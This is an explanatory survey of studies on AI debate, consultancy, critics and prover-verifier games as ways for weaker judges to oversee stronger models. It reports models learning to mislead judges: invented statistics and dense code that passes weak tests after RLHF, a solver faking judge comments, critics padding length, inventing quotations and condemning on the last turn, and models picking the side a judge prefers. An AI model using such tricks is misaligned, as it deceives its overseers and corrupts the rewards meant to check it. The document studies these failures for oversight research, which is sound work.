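UK AISI is seeking research on how the wisdom of crowds and group discussion could support human judges. Carro and colleagues offer some early evidence. They formed 72 groups of three from people who had judged the same debate separately, and calculated how each group would have voted, including in a weighted vote where more confident judges counted for more.

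| Groups | Majority vote before and after debate | Weighted vote before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Most members had the correct general belief | 66.7% → 83.3% | 72.2% → 86.1% |
| Most members had the mistaken general belief | 19.4% → 41.7% | 19.4% → 44.4% |
| All | 43.1% → 62.5% | 45.8% → 65.3% |

The weighted vote had the highest final accuracy of any method tried with people, but its 19-point gain overstates the benefit of voting. Individual accuracy in the three experiments that supplied the groups rose from about 48% before the debate to 59% after it. Voting improved the final result by roughly four to seven points but also lowered the starting accuracy, because most judges were wrong before the debate and the vote amplified their errors. The comparison is approximate because the groups included only two thirds of those individuals.

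Groups with a mistaken majority were still wrong more than half the time after a debate and a weighted vote, as the argument about shared errors predicts. Debate helped these groups by changing some members' minds, but voting could not correct a belief that most members still held.

Weighting votes by confidence produced the right verdict in 47 of the 72 groups, only two more than a simple majority did. It could also give extra votes to a debater who made one member more confident without making that member more accurate, as consultants did with judges.

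Discussion did not help people either. In one condition, two to four judges talked online for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after. In another condition, each person discussed the debate with two AIs that had to defend opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, a change that could easily be due to chance. By the end, people in both conditions were 13 to 15 points more confident than before the debate.

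AI judges can lose a right answer when they discuss it as a group. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, 54% of those in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5% of those in the majority. Requiring agreement cut accuracy from 49% to 44%. Even without that requirement, minority judges with a correct general belief gave up right answers somewhat more often than minority judges with a mistaken belief adopted them.

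Mixed AI panels of seven judges, based on various models and each given a different invented background, improved from 58% to 64% through discussion, while panels of seven copies of one model slipped from 51% to 48%. The mixed panels differed in both model and background, so the experiment can't show which difference helped. Carro and colleagues did not test votes by mixed AI panels or compare mixed and uniform juries of people.

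Different models can make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of whether answers were correct. The best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge, because the strongest models made mostly the same mistakes. According to the study, choosing judges with different errors would require knowing in advance which questions each one gets wrong.

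People may differ from one another more than AI models do, but a bias such as a preference for longer arguments could still affect most of a jury. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' study also had to defend fixed statements, so they could not look for claims that would fool a particular jury. To test whether a mixed jury resists judge hacking, researchers would have to let debaters choose the final claims and reward them for choosing claims that most jurors get wrong.

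## When does debate help if nothing is hidden from the judge?

The official already has every page of the AI's calculations about the lead pipes, so a debate can help only by making the answer easier to check. In the experiments with hidden stories, a debate could help by revealing quotations the judge hadn't seen.

Most of the evidence on this comes from weaker AI models acting as judges, so it is indirect evidence about people. Kenton and colleagues used AI judges because they are cheaper and faster than people, and because researchers can choose how weak to make them. Elasky and colleagues are also interested in AI judges themselves, because developers already use them to grade answers in training. They ask whether debate makes those grades more accurate. People and AI judges can also react differently to the same debates. Carro and colleagues found in 2026 that people gained more from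 debates than most AI judges did.

### A broad test on nine kinds of question

Kenton and colleagues took 128 questions from each of nine existing tests and gave each question one right and one wrong answer. In three of the tests, answering required an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Five of these six covered mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions, college-level exam subjects and very difficult science. The sixth asked about images.

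Gemini Pro 1.5, the strongest model in the study, played all the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy across all the tasks, but it compared much less favorably with having judges answer alone. The table shows the second comparison for the five text-only tests where nothing was hidden from the judge.

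| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Less accurate |

Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and that Gemini Pro 1.5 had no disadvantage that debate could offset. The two judges of intermediate strength are the best guide to how a weaker supervisor would do, and they gained little or nothing from debate. One significant improvement among four comparisons is weak evidence that debate helps. On the questions about images, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, its results with debate did not differ significantly from its results when answering alone.

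When the article was hidden, every judge except Gemma 7B did better with debate than without it. But all four judges did best when they read the article themselves, so debate is a poor substitute for evidence that a judge can use directly.

Changes to the debates made little difference to the judges' accuracy. Judges did about as well after one round as after three. Debaters seemed more persuasive when they could write four versions of each argument and pick the most persuasive one, but the verdicts were not significantly more accurate. Stronger debaters led to better verdicts mainly when an article was hidden from the judge, who then depended on them for information.

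Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either made no significant difference or made the verdict worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges that worked through a question themselves gave less attention to the debaters' better reasoning. They also suggest that the judges were badly prepared, because developers train and test models mostly on answering questions and far less on weighing two opposing cases. Training a model to judge debates might therefore improve its verdicts, but Kenton and colleagues did not try it.

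### What changes when the AI picks its side

Debate's wins over consultancy are less impressive than they look, because the experimenters made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. Open consultancy removes this handicap. Kenton and colleagues compared it with open debate, in which one AI picks its answer and the other has to defend the opposite one.

In open consultancy, judges were about equally convinced by the AI whether it had picked the right or the wrong answer. In open debate, they agreed with the AI's choice less often, rejecting somewhat more right answers but many more wrong ones. When nothing was hidden, these two effects roughly cancelled out, so the protocols were about equally accurate overall. When an article was hidden, open consultancy was more accurate.

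Two protocols can be equally accurate and still differ in an important way. For example, suppose the AI picks the right answer to 80 of 100 questions.

| Protocol | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 74 |
| Open debate | 64 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 74 |

The consultancy judge accepts 90% of answers whether they are right or wrong, so its verdicts give no information about which are right. Training the AI on these verdicts would reward 18 wrong answers under consultancy and 10 under debate.

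Neither open protocol involved any training, so the consultants had not learned to pick whichever side the judge would believe. In a forum discussion of the study by Kenton and colleagues, one reader proposed an easy way to imitate a consultant that had: the AI would write eight arguments for each answer and submit the one that the judge found most convincing. The reader admitted that this assumes an AI that can predict its judge perfectly, which current models can't do. A more thorough test would train the consultant to be convincing and add a tiny reward for bad answers. If the consultant still ended up honest, it must have been because honesty was well rewarded in training, not because of luck.

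### Do AIs argue better for what they believe?

The case for debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Most experiments treat the debater with the wrong answer as the liar, but an AI that sincerely believes a wrong answer isn't lying and may defend it well. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried to separate belief from truth by using questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas such as whether to break the law to keep a promise.

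The researchers asked four models each question five times, and again in different words. They took a model's most common answer as its belief and dropped every question on which any model changed its answer after the rewording, which left 145 of 300. The models then debated each other in front of a weaker AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and each argued both for and against its own belief.

All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, in both debate and consultancy. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is hard. But this advantage would help a judge find the truth only if the AI's beliefs were mostly true. An AI that believed the official's pipes were safe would have the same advantage even if they were not.

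The judge's own opinions may also explain part of the result. In debates where both sides spoke at once, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question and, on average, picked the same side in about 85% of them, whichever model was defending it. If the judge and the debaters shared many moral views, models would win more often when defending their own beliefs simply because the judge already agreed. Carro and colleagues did not measure the judge's beliefs but think those beliefs played a substantial role.

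When GPT-5 compared single arguments without knowing which side their author believed, it rated the ones that contradicted the author's belief as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also tended to cite more evidence and attack the opponent more. The researchers point out that lying takes people more effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, but they don't know whether anything similar happens in AI models.

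The study also raises a problem for open protocols, which rely on the AI to pick the side it believes. Before some debates, the researchers told models that the judge had values opposed to their own and asked which side they wanted to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but did this much less when they knew nothing about the judge. An AI that could tell the official was hoping for good news might therefore choose to argue that the pipes were safe.

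When debaters took turns, the second speaker also had an advantage, winning significantly more often than chance in all but one of the pairings. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between taking turns and speaking at the same time, but their questions had right answers. Letting both sides write at once, without seeing each other's latest argument, is an easy way to remove the advantage.

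### When both debaters are wrong

In the experiments with two fixed answers, one debater is always right, but in practice both AIs can be wrong. In *Inference-Time Generative Debates on Coding and Reasoning Tasks for Scalable Oversight* (February 2026), Elasky and Nakasako let the AIs write their own solutions to programming problems and abstract puzzles, and let the judge accept both solutions, one or neither. GPT-5-mini debated with the weaker GPT-5-nano as judge, and a small Qwen model debated with a smaller one as judge.

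Debate led to less accurate verdicts than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, tied with it in four and did better in one. Judges who saw only the solutions were usually at least as accurate as judges who also read a debate.

The worst failures came when both solutions were wrong. On the programming problems, the GPT-5-nano judge gave the right verdict in 62% of these cases after hearing two consultants who did not respond to each other, but only 11% after a debate. Its overall false-positive rate was 30% when it saw only the solutions, 39% with the two consultants and 90% with the debate.

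Elasky and Nakasako's explanation is that two confident debaters answering each other's objections made it seem that one of them had to be right. The official could be misled in the same way if neither of two treatments was safe for the pipes, but two AIs argued at length over which one was. A judge needs to be able to reject both answers, and someone in the debate needs a reason to argue for that.

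Debate beat consultancy only on the puzzles, in a format with one solution and a critic. The debaters wrote four versions of each speech and used the one that scored highest. Debate then reached 80.1% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for consultancy. Selecting speeches this way mainly reduced the number of wrong solutions the judge accepted.

### A critic that may agree

A few months later, Elasky and colleagues obtained better results with stronger models. One AI, the proposer, solved a problem, and a critic then decided whether to agree with the solution. Both argued for their views over two rounds, and the judge ruled on the solution. Elasky and colleagues compared this protocol with open consultancy.

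The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. The judge always saw the problem and the full solution. The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone, how much debate changed the judge's macro-F1 score compared with consultancy, and how often the judge checked the solution for itself when it reached a correct verdict.

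| Task | Proposer and critic (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +7.3 or +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
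| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

Debate significantly improved the judge's verdicts in the first three pairings and had no measurable effect in the other two. The third pairing has two figures because the researchers tried two sets of instructions for the judge. The simpler instructions improved the consultancy verdicts and halved debate's lead, so Elasky and colleagues consider 7.3 points the safer estimate. They did not repeat the puzzles with the simpler instructions, which might shrink those larger gains too.

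In the three successful pairings, debate cut the false-positive rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected about as many right answers as before. An explanation from the proposer alone had helped judges recognise correct solutions but also made them accept more wrong ones. The critic gave them something definite to test, such as an input that would make a program fail or a grid that broke the proposed rule. Claude Opus 4.5 was a partial exception. As a judge, it tended to reject too many right answers, and most of the verdicts that debate changed were from rejecting a right answer to accepting it.

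**The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just at solving the problems.** In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them. But in the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better at recognising wrong solutions than the judge was after reading the solution alone.

**The judge has to check what the critic claims.** In the successful pairings, judges tested the critic's objections. The gpt-oss-20B judge often just summarised the critic's view, and it checked far fewer solutions with a critic than without one.

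The critic's opening statement accounted for the whole gain. When the researchers removed all the later arguments and rebuttals, judges in the successful pairings reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. Later turns may still help a weaker judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an extra turn for the first debater helped an AI judge that could not reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than fifty words, but early tests showed no such benefit for a normal judge. Elasky and colleagues studied only finished models, so rebuttals could still be useful during training.

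### How much do these gains prove?

Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general law. The critic's advantage and the judge's habit of checking always appeared together, so the experiment can't show what happens when only one is present. Both may also be side effects of general ability. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a shorter account of the work, describes the difference as a minimum level of ability the judge must reach.

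A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* objected that macro-F1 can rise without any improvement in judgement. If half the answers are right and a judge guesses, its accuracy is 50% however often it guesses "right", but its macro-F1 is about 0.40 if it guesses "right" 90% of the time and 0.50 if it does so half the time. A debate could therefore add ten points just by making a trusting judge more suspicious. But a judge that only became more suspicious would also reject more right answers. The judges in the successful pairings did not, so at least part of the improvement must be real.

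The same commenter argued that a critic that is free to agree is part of a more elaborate grading system rather than an opponent. The researchers accepted that their form of debate isn't adversarial. This limits what the study can show about deception, because no critic had to attack a solution it considered correct.

The judge may also have contributed little in the successful pairings. Its macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's, so a developer could have got almost equally good grades by accepting the critic's judgments. A separate judge is more valuable when the critic might mislead, but the experiment did not create that risk.

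### Can a little checking do harm?

A small experiment posted on a forum in 2026 suggests that a judge can also check claims badly. The judge could not read the source text, so there was an information gap, but the experiment varied how much the judge could verify. Two copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model debated 106 questions about fictional countries, three times each. One defended the right answer and the other a plausible wrong one. Before giving its verdict, the judge could ask another AI whether the text supported particular claims from the debate.

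| Fact-checks allowed | Larger judge chose the wrong answer | Smaller judge chose the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% (39 debates only) | Not tested |

The larger judge, which was the same model as the debaters, made more mistakes with one to five checks than with none. In about 60% of the cases where checking turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, the fact-checker had wrongly undermined a claim that was true or nearly true. For example, the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text described the payment but did not mention whether there was a dispute. The fact-checker answered no, when it should have answered that the text didn't address the claim.

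The smaller judge usually made a different mistake. It checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, then trusted that debater's conclusion. People could easily make the same mistake. If the official confirmed that the AI had copied the town's water temperature correctly, they might trust the rest of the calculation more, even though the error was in the acidity.

This was one informal experiment with an unreliable fact-checker and older models, so its results are tentative. They suggest that a judge with time to check only one or two claims should choose ones that would change the verdict.

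### Which conditions fit the mixed results?

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from what they compare debate with. Debate easily beats a consultant that has to defend a wrong answer half the time, but it often does no better than a judge who answers alone or reads the AIs' solutions.

Debate also needs to give the judge something it lacks. The Gemini Pro 1.5 judge already had the debaters' skills, and in the two unsuccessful pairings in Elasky and colleagues' study, the critics were no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. This could also explain why debate works more reliably when a text is hidden from the judge, since even a mediocre debater then has useful information. However, a large difference in ability doesn't guarantee success, because the judge must still be able to use the arguments, which Gemma 7B apparently could not do.

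Checking seems to help only judges who are good enough at it. This may be why step-by-step reasoning did not help the judges in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, while the successful judges in the 2026 study did their own checking. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies used different models and tasks. Finally, someone has to challenge the wrong answer. The critic in the 2026 study could do so without defending a rival solution, whereas two debaters who were both wrong could make the judge forget that both could be wrong.

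Developers could test for these conditions before relying on debate. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring whether the critic beats the judge on the kind of problem in question, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. But this requires problems with known answers, so for a research plan or an experimental design, where debate would be most useful, developers would have to assume that results from code and puzzles carry over. Elasky and colleagues present that assumption as a hypothesis.

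Nobody has tested the two conditions directly on people. It would be easy to find a critic with an advantage, since almost any competent one would know more about water chemistry than the official. The official would find it harder to check the critic's claims. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, online research made people more confident even in wrong answers. If a critic objected to the choice of equation in the pipe calculations, the official would probably have to trust the critic.

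## What happens when AIs are trained to win over the judge?

Most of the debaters, critics and consultants in the experiments so far were already-trained models following a prompt. If a developer uses the judge's verdicts as a training reward, training changes the AI in whatever ways win more verdicts. Some of those changes improve its answers, and others exploit the judge's mistakes.

Suppose a judge accepts 20% of an AI's wrong answers when they come with a plain explanation and 60% when they come with an invented statistic. Before training, the AI might invent a statistic in one wrong answer out of a hundred. The judge would then accept 20.4% of its wrong answers, and a test would hardly show the weakness. But training rewards answers the judge accepts, so wrong answers with invented statistics are rewarded three times as often and become more common, even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive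 anyone. Once every wrong answer contains an invented statistic, the judge accepts 60% of them.

In two of the experiments below, people checked the AI's outputs. One experiment used ordinary training for human approval, and the other trained the AI to write solutions that are easy to check. In both, an automatic stand-in for people supplied the rewards during training. The experiments on debate used only AI judges, so they are indirect evidence about human judges.

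### Training for human approval

Developers commonly train AIs with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they collect human ratings of answers, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and then train the AI to score well with the reward model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how this training affects the people who check the answers. The setup resembles open consultancy because the AI has no opponent.

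The researchers trained one small model to answer QuALITY's story questions and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on human verdicts on arguments about such stories and the other on votes from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare chatbots. A pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs by trying a few simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests.

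People then judged answers from before and after training without being told which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per story question and could consult the text. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run it.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in answers people approved | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
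|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. The false-positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. The students also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the rise either.

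Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, and readers noticed. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence looked more authoritative. One reader accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of made-up statistics. The programs the model wrote after training were harder to read, so the students evaluating them relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test the students wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but often failed the students' first test.

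In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind these results and found two serious problems with the story experiments. The training program had cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens (word fragments), about a tenth of the average length, which by GPT-4o's assessment left 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward model received none of the story, so it had no way to reward the AI for being right. With both problems, the AI could learn little except how to sound plausible.

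When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer AI and let it reason step by step, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They reran only the version with general chatbot votes and did not repeat the human study. When they used the new setup with the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation for the original result. They defined reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward rises. That definition is narrow, because an AI whose accuracy stays at chance could still become more persuasive.

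The programming experiment had milder problems. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense programs that people found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that Wen and colleagues measured how strong the effect is in ordinary training. According to the critique, Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since human raters often have to judge without the full facts. Their paper does not mention the shortened stories.

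The rise in false positives among people is real, but its size may differ for a developer who gives the AI and the reward model the material they need. The finding is more relevant to questions where the grader can't check the answer. If a town official's approval were the reward, and the official couldn't follow any of the calculations about the lead pipes, training would have the same problem, because the official would have difficulty telling a right answer from a plausible one.

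### The first success with trained debaters

In theory, tricks should help a debater less when an opponent can point them out. In 2023, Radhakrishnan described an early attempt to train debaters that did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. A year later, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first improvement, using an 8-billion-parameter model that is very weak by today's standards.

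The debaters argued about stories the judge could not see, each defending an assigned answer. At each turn the model wrote two versions of its speech, and the judge scored the debates that followed from each. Training made the model more likely to write the version that led to the higher score. The judge was a GPT-4-Turbo model that the researchers had trained on human verdicts from earlier debate studies, partly because the original model agreed with a consultant 72% of the time.

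During training, the model's estimated win rate against an average version of itself rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by about four percentage points, although the judge had not changed and the training reward did not depend on which answer was true. The same kind of training also made consultants more convincing but did not make verdicts on them more accurate.

The two kinds of training also produced different habits. Fully trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had at the start. Consultants quoted less, though this change was barely significant. In their second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated the first. The researchers then had another AI, GPT-4o, judge the same models. The debaters that won most often before the first judge also won most often before the second (a correlation of 0.98), but the match was much weaker for consultants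 (0.51). Consultants had apparently learned what pleased one particular judge, while debaters had learned habits that worked on both, such as providing evidence.

However, the gain was small, and the experiment could not show whether debate would still protect a judge who had all the material but could be misled about the reasoning.

### A solver, a critic and a judge that never learns

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published by a team at Google DeepMind in August 2026, tested this on mathematics with much more capable models. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. Each round of training works as follows:

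1. The solver, Alice, receives a problem similar to those in a demanding American school competition. She reasons in private and writes a solution for the others to read.
2. The critic, Bob, reads the solution and writes a critique. Depending on the run, he may use up to 50, 100 or 150 words, and going over the limit costs him part of his reward.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. It does this eight times independently.
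4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob receives the rest. If she wins six of the eight votes, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.
5. The rewards update the single model that plays both Alice and Bob. The judge, a smaller model, stays frozen, meaning that training never changes it.

Alice started out slightly worse at the problems than the judge but soon overtook it. When training Alice with a critic, the researchers used the true answers only to measure what was happening. For comparison, they also trained Alice with the same judge but no critic and, separately, with the true answers as the reward. Developers can't use true answers as the reward on the questions for which they would need debate.

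The researchers defined reward hacking as a fall in how well the judge's verdicts match the truth. They measured the match with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

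An invented example shows why the reward alone would be misleading. Alice gets 70 of 100 problems right. Early in training, the judge accepts 63 of her right answers and 9 of her wrong ones, for an average reward of 0.72 and an MCC of 0.61. Later she still gets 70 right, but the judge accepts 68 of her right answers and 24 of her wrong ones. Her average reward rises to 0.92, while the MCC falls to 0.29. A developer who saw only the reward would think she had improved.

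In the runs without a critic, Alice's reward similarly kept rising while the judge's MCC fell. Alice's accuracy improved at first, then declined. With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| What Alice's reward depended on | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Verdicts without a critic | 72.6% |
| Verdicts after a critique | 74.7% |
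| True answers | 77.3% |

True answers were worth 4.7 points more than verdicts without a critic, and debate gained 2.1 of those points. The researchers therefore say that debate recovered about 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

This percentage is less certain than it looks because it is the ratio of two small differences. Only one run used true answers. Debate would have recovered 37% of the gap if that run's peak had been one point higher, and 57% if it had been one point lower.

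The stability is more valuable than the two extra points because a developer without true answers can't see when accuracy peaks, and so can't stop training at the right moment. Without a critic, a run that goes on too long makes the AI worse while its reward makes it look better. Debate slowed training, since only about half of each batch taught Alice to solve problems and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter.

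Without a critic, Alice exploited the judge by writing fake comments from the judge or from Bob. These appeared in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. She also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob as critic, Alice did not develop the habit of faking comments, though she still skipped steps and occasionally called a problem flawed.

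In another test, which used only a fifth of the training problems, the AI's learned skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than its learned skill at solving them. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, the AI could learn to use a trick everywhere after it works on just a few questions.

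They also tried two ways to help the judge without a critic: having the judge choose the better of two solutions from Alice, and making Alice write in short numbered steps. Both did worse than ordinary training without a critic, and the comparisons led to faster reward hacking. So a format that looks easier to judge may offer little protection once an AI is trained against it.

### Critics that learn to exploit the judge

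Debate gives the critic the same incentive to exploit the judge. In the DeepMind team's early runs, which had no word limits, the critic began writing much longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem because the judge gave too much weight to length. The researchers think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players. Their word limits prevented it but also kept the critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

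Even with the limits, Bob stopped being an honest critic. He was told to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. But he earned nothing when Alice won, so by the end he rarely conceded and sometimes quibbled over the wording of the problem instead. He ended up behaving the same way when he was told to present the strongest case against Alice. The critic that Elasky and colleagues tested could agree with a solution, but this kind of reward would train it not to.

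Even when the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, her accuracy started much lower but rose to a similar peak during training, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. They describe this as a mild test, since an AI that had learned to mislead in earlier training might be harder to correct than one merely following an instruction.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Bob with the true answers, and he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. But when they rewarded him for convincing the frozen judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. A critic may therefore be able to tell that an answer is wrong and still fail to convince the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too erratic for Bob to learn from, or that the judge too rarely changed its initial verdict.

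Also in 2026, Wells and colleagues trained a solver and a critic in a similar way and saw judge hacking more clearly. According to the summary in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the solver's accuracy rose while the critic won over the judge with baseless objections. The critic used strong, emotive language to call solutions incomplete or insufficient whether or not they were. In a longer version with a rebuttal, it learned to agree with the solution in its first critique and then condemn it in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

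The solver still improved. This can happen even when the judge rejects most right solutions, as long as it accepts them more often than wrong ones. Suppose the critic's attacks are so effective that the judge accepts only 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. Right solutions still win three times as often, so training continues to favour them. A developer who only wanted a better solver might accept this, but the official would need a verdict on one answer about the pipes and could not use a judge that rejects 70% of right answers.

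Instead of training the AIs, which takes more compute, Gould and colleagues (2026) had a model write many solutions to each problem, many critiques of each solution and, in some tests, several rebuttals to each critique. They then selected the versions that did best with the judge, to imitate the effect of training. When they selected solutions without any critic, accuracy fell on programming problems even though the solutions won over the judge more often. Adding a critic prevented this. Selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable difference compared with using an ordinary critique. Adding rebuttals raised accuracy on programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

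| | *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | Wells and colleagues | Gould and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the AIs adapted to the judge | Training | Training | Selection among samples |
| Problems | Hard mathematics with room to improve | Easier mathematics that the AI could mostly solve already | Programming, puzzles and formal proofs |
| Judge | Smaller model that reasoned before each verdict | A much smaller model, or the same model as the debaters | Weaker models that answered without reasoning |
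| Longest critique | 50 to 150 words | Roughly 500 words | No comparable limit |
| Effect of the critic | Judge stayed reliable for longer | Judge rejected more right solutions | Accuracy rose, but selecting the best critiques added little |

The first two experiments both rewarded the critic only when the judge rejected the solution, and in their basic versions both let it speak last. The different outcomes must have another cause, probably the word limits, the judge's ability or the difficulty of the problems. The DeepMind team's tests suggest that the judge's ability matters. When their judge could not reason before answering, Bob began to invent quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. An extra turn helped this weaker judge, but in it Alice used capital letters and accusations as well as arguments.

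Results also conflict on whether the critic needs training. Gould and colleagues' results suggest that an ordinary critic is enough, while in the DeepMind team's early tests, debates with a critic that did not learn worked no better than having no critic. Selection applies weaker pressure than training, which may explain the difference. It can only pick out tricks that the model already produces occasionally, one problem at a time. Training can make a rare trick routine across problems, and a critic that never changes may be unable to counter it. Gould and colleagues also used only 28 problems in their main tests and could not rule out a small benefit from better critiques.

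### Training solutions to be easy to check

Developers could also train the judge along with the AI and reward the AI for work that the judge can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this at OpenAI with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be right.

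The prover played two roles. It received the highest reward for convincing the verifier with a correct solution when it was "helpful", and with a wrong one when it was "sneaky". After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from all previous provers, so that it learned to recognise their latest ways of misleading it. Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find a convincing wrong solution, and its errors became subtler. In one late example, the only flaw was a mistake in turning the words of the problem into an equation.

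Unlike debate, the method needs known correct answers to train both models. Its success also depends on the size of the verifier. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked, but one with a ten-thousandth made training unstable. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes too easily.

Kirchner and colleagues then gave people 45 seconds to check each solution. They first tested a prover trained only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem several times over and eventually became almost unintelligible, though the answers were usually correct. People became slower and less accurate at checking them. OpenAI reported that people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from a less heavily trained model.

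By contrast, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately with each round. By the end, they checked these solutions about as well as the ones from before training, even though the prover now solved many more problems. This is evidence that work a small AI can check is also easier for people to check. People got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds, which suggests that tricks that fool an AI judge can also fool people. But that result comes from a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws.

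However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correct answers, a loss that the researchers call a legibility tax. They thought it might be avoidable, because the same text had to serve as both the AI's working and its explanation to the checker. An AI could instead solve the problem by any method, and a second model could then rewrite the solution for the reader.

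*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tried this with a "translator" model that rewrites finished solutions so they are easier to check. The solutions became easier to follow without losing accuracy, but the researchers left tests with people for later work. For the official, such a translator could turn two pages of dense calculations into steps that name each assumption, such as the acidity of the water. It would have to keep any mistake visible, since a clear rewrite that hid the wrong acidity would be worse than the original.

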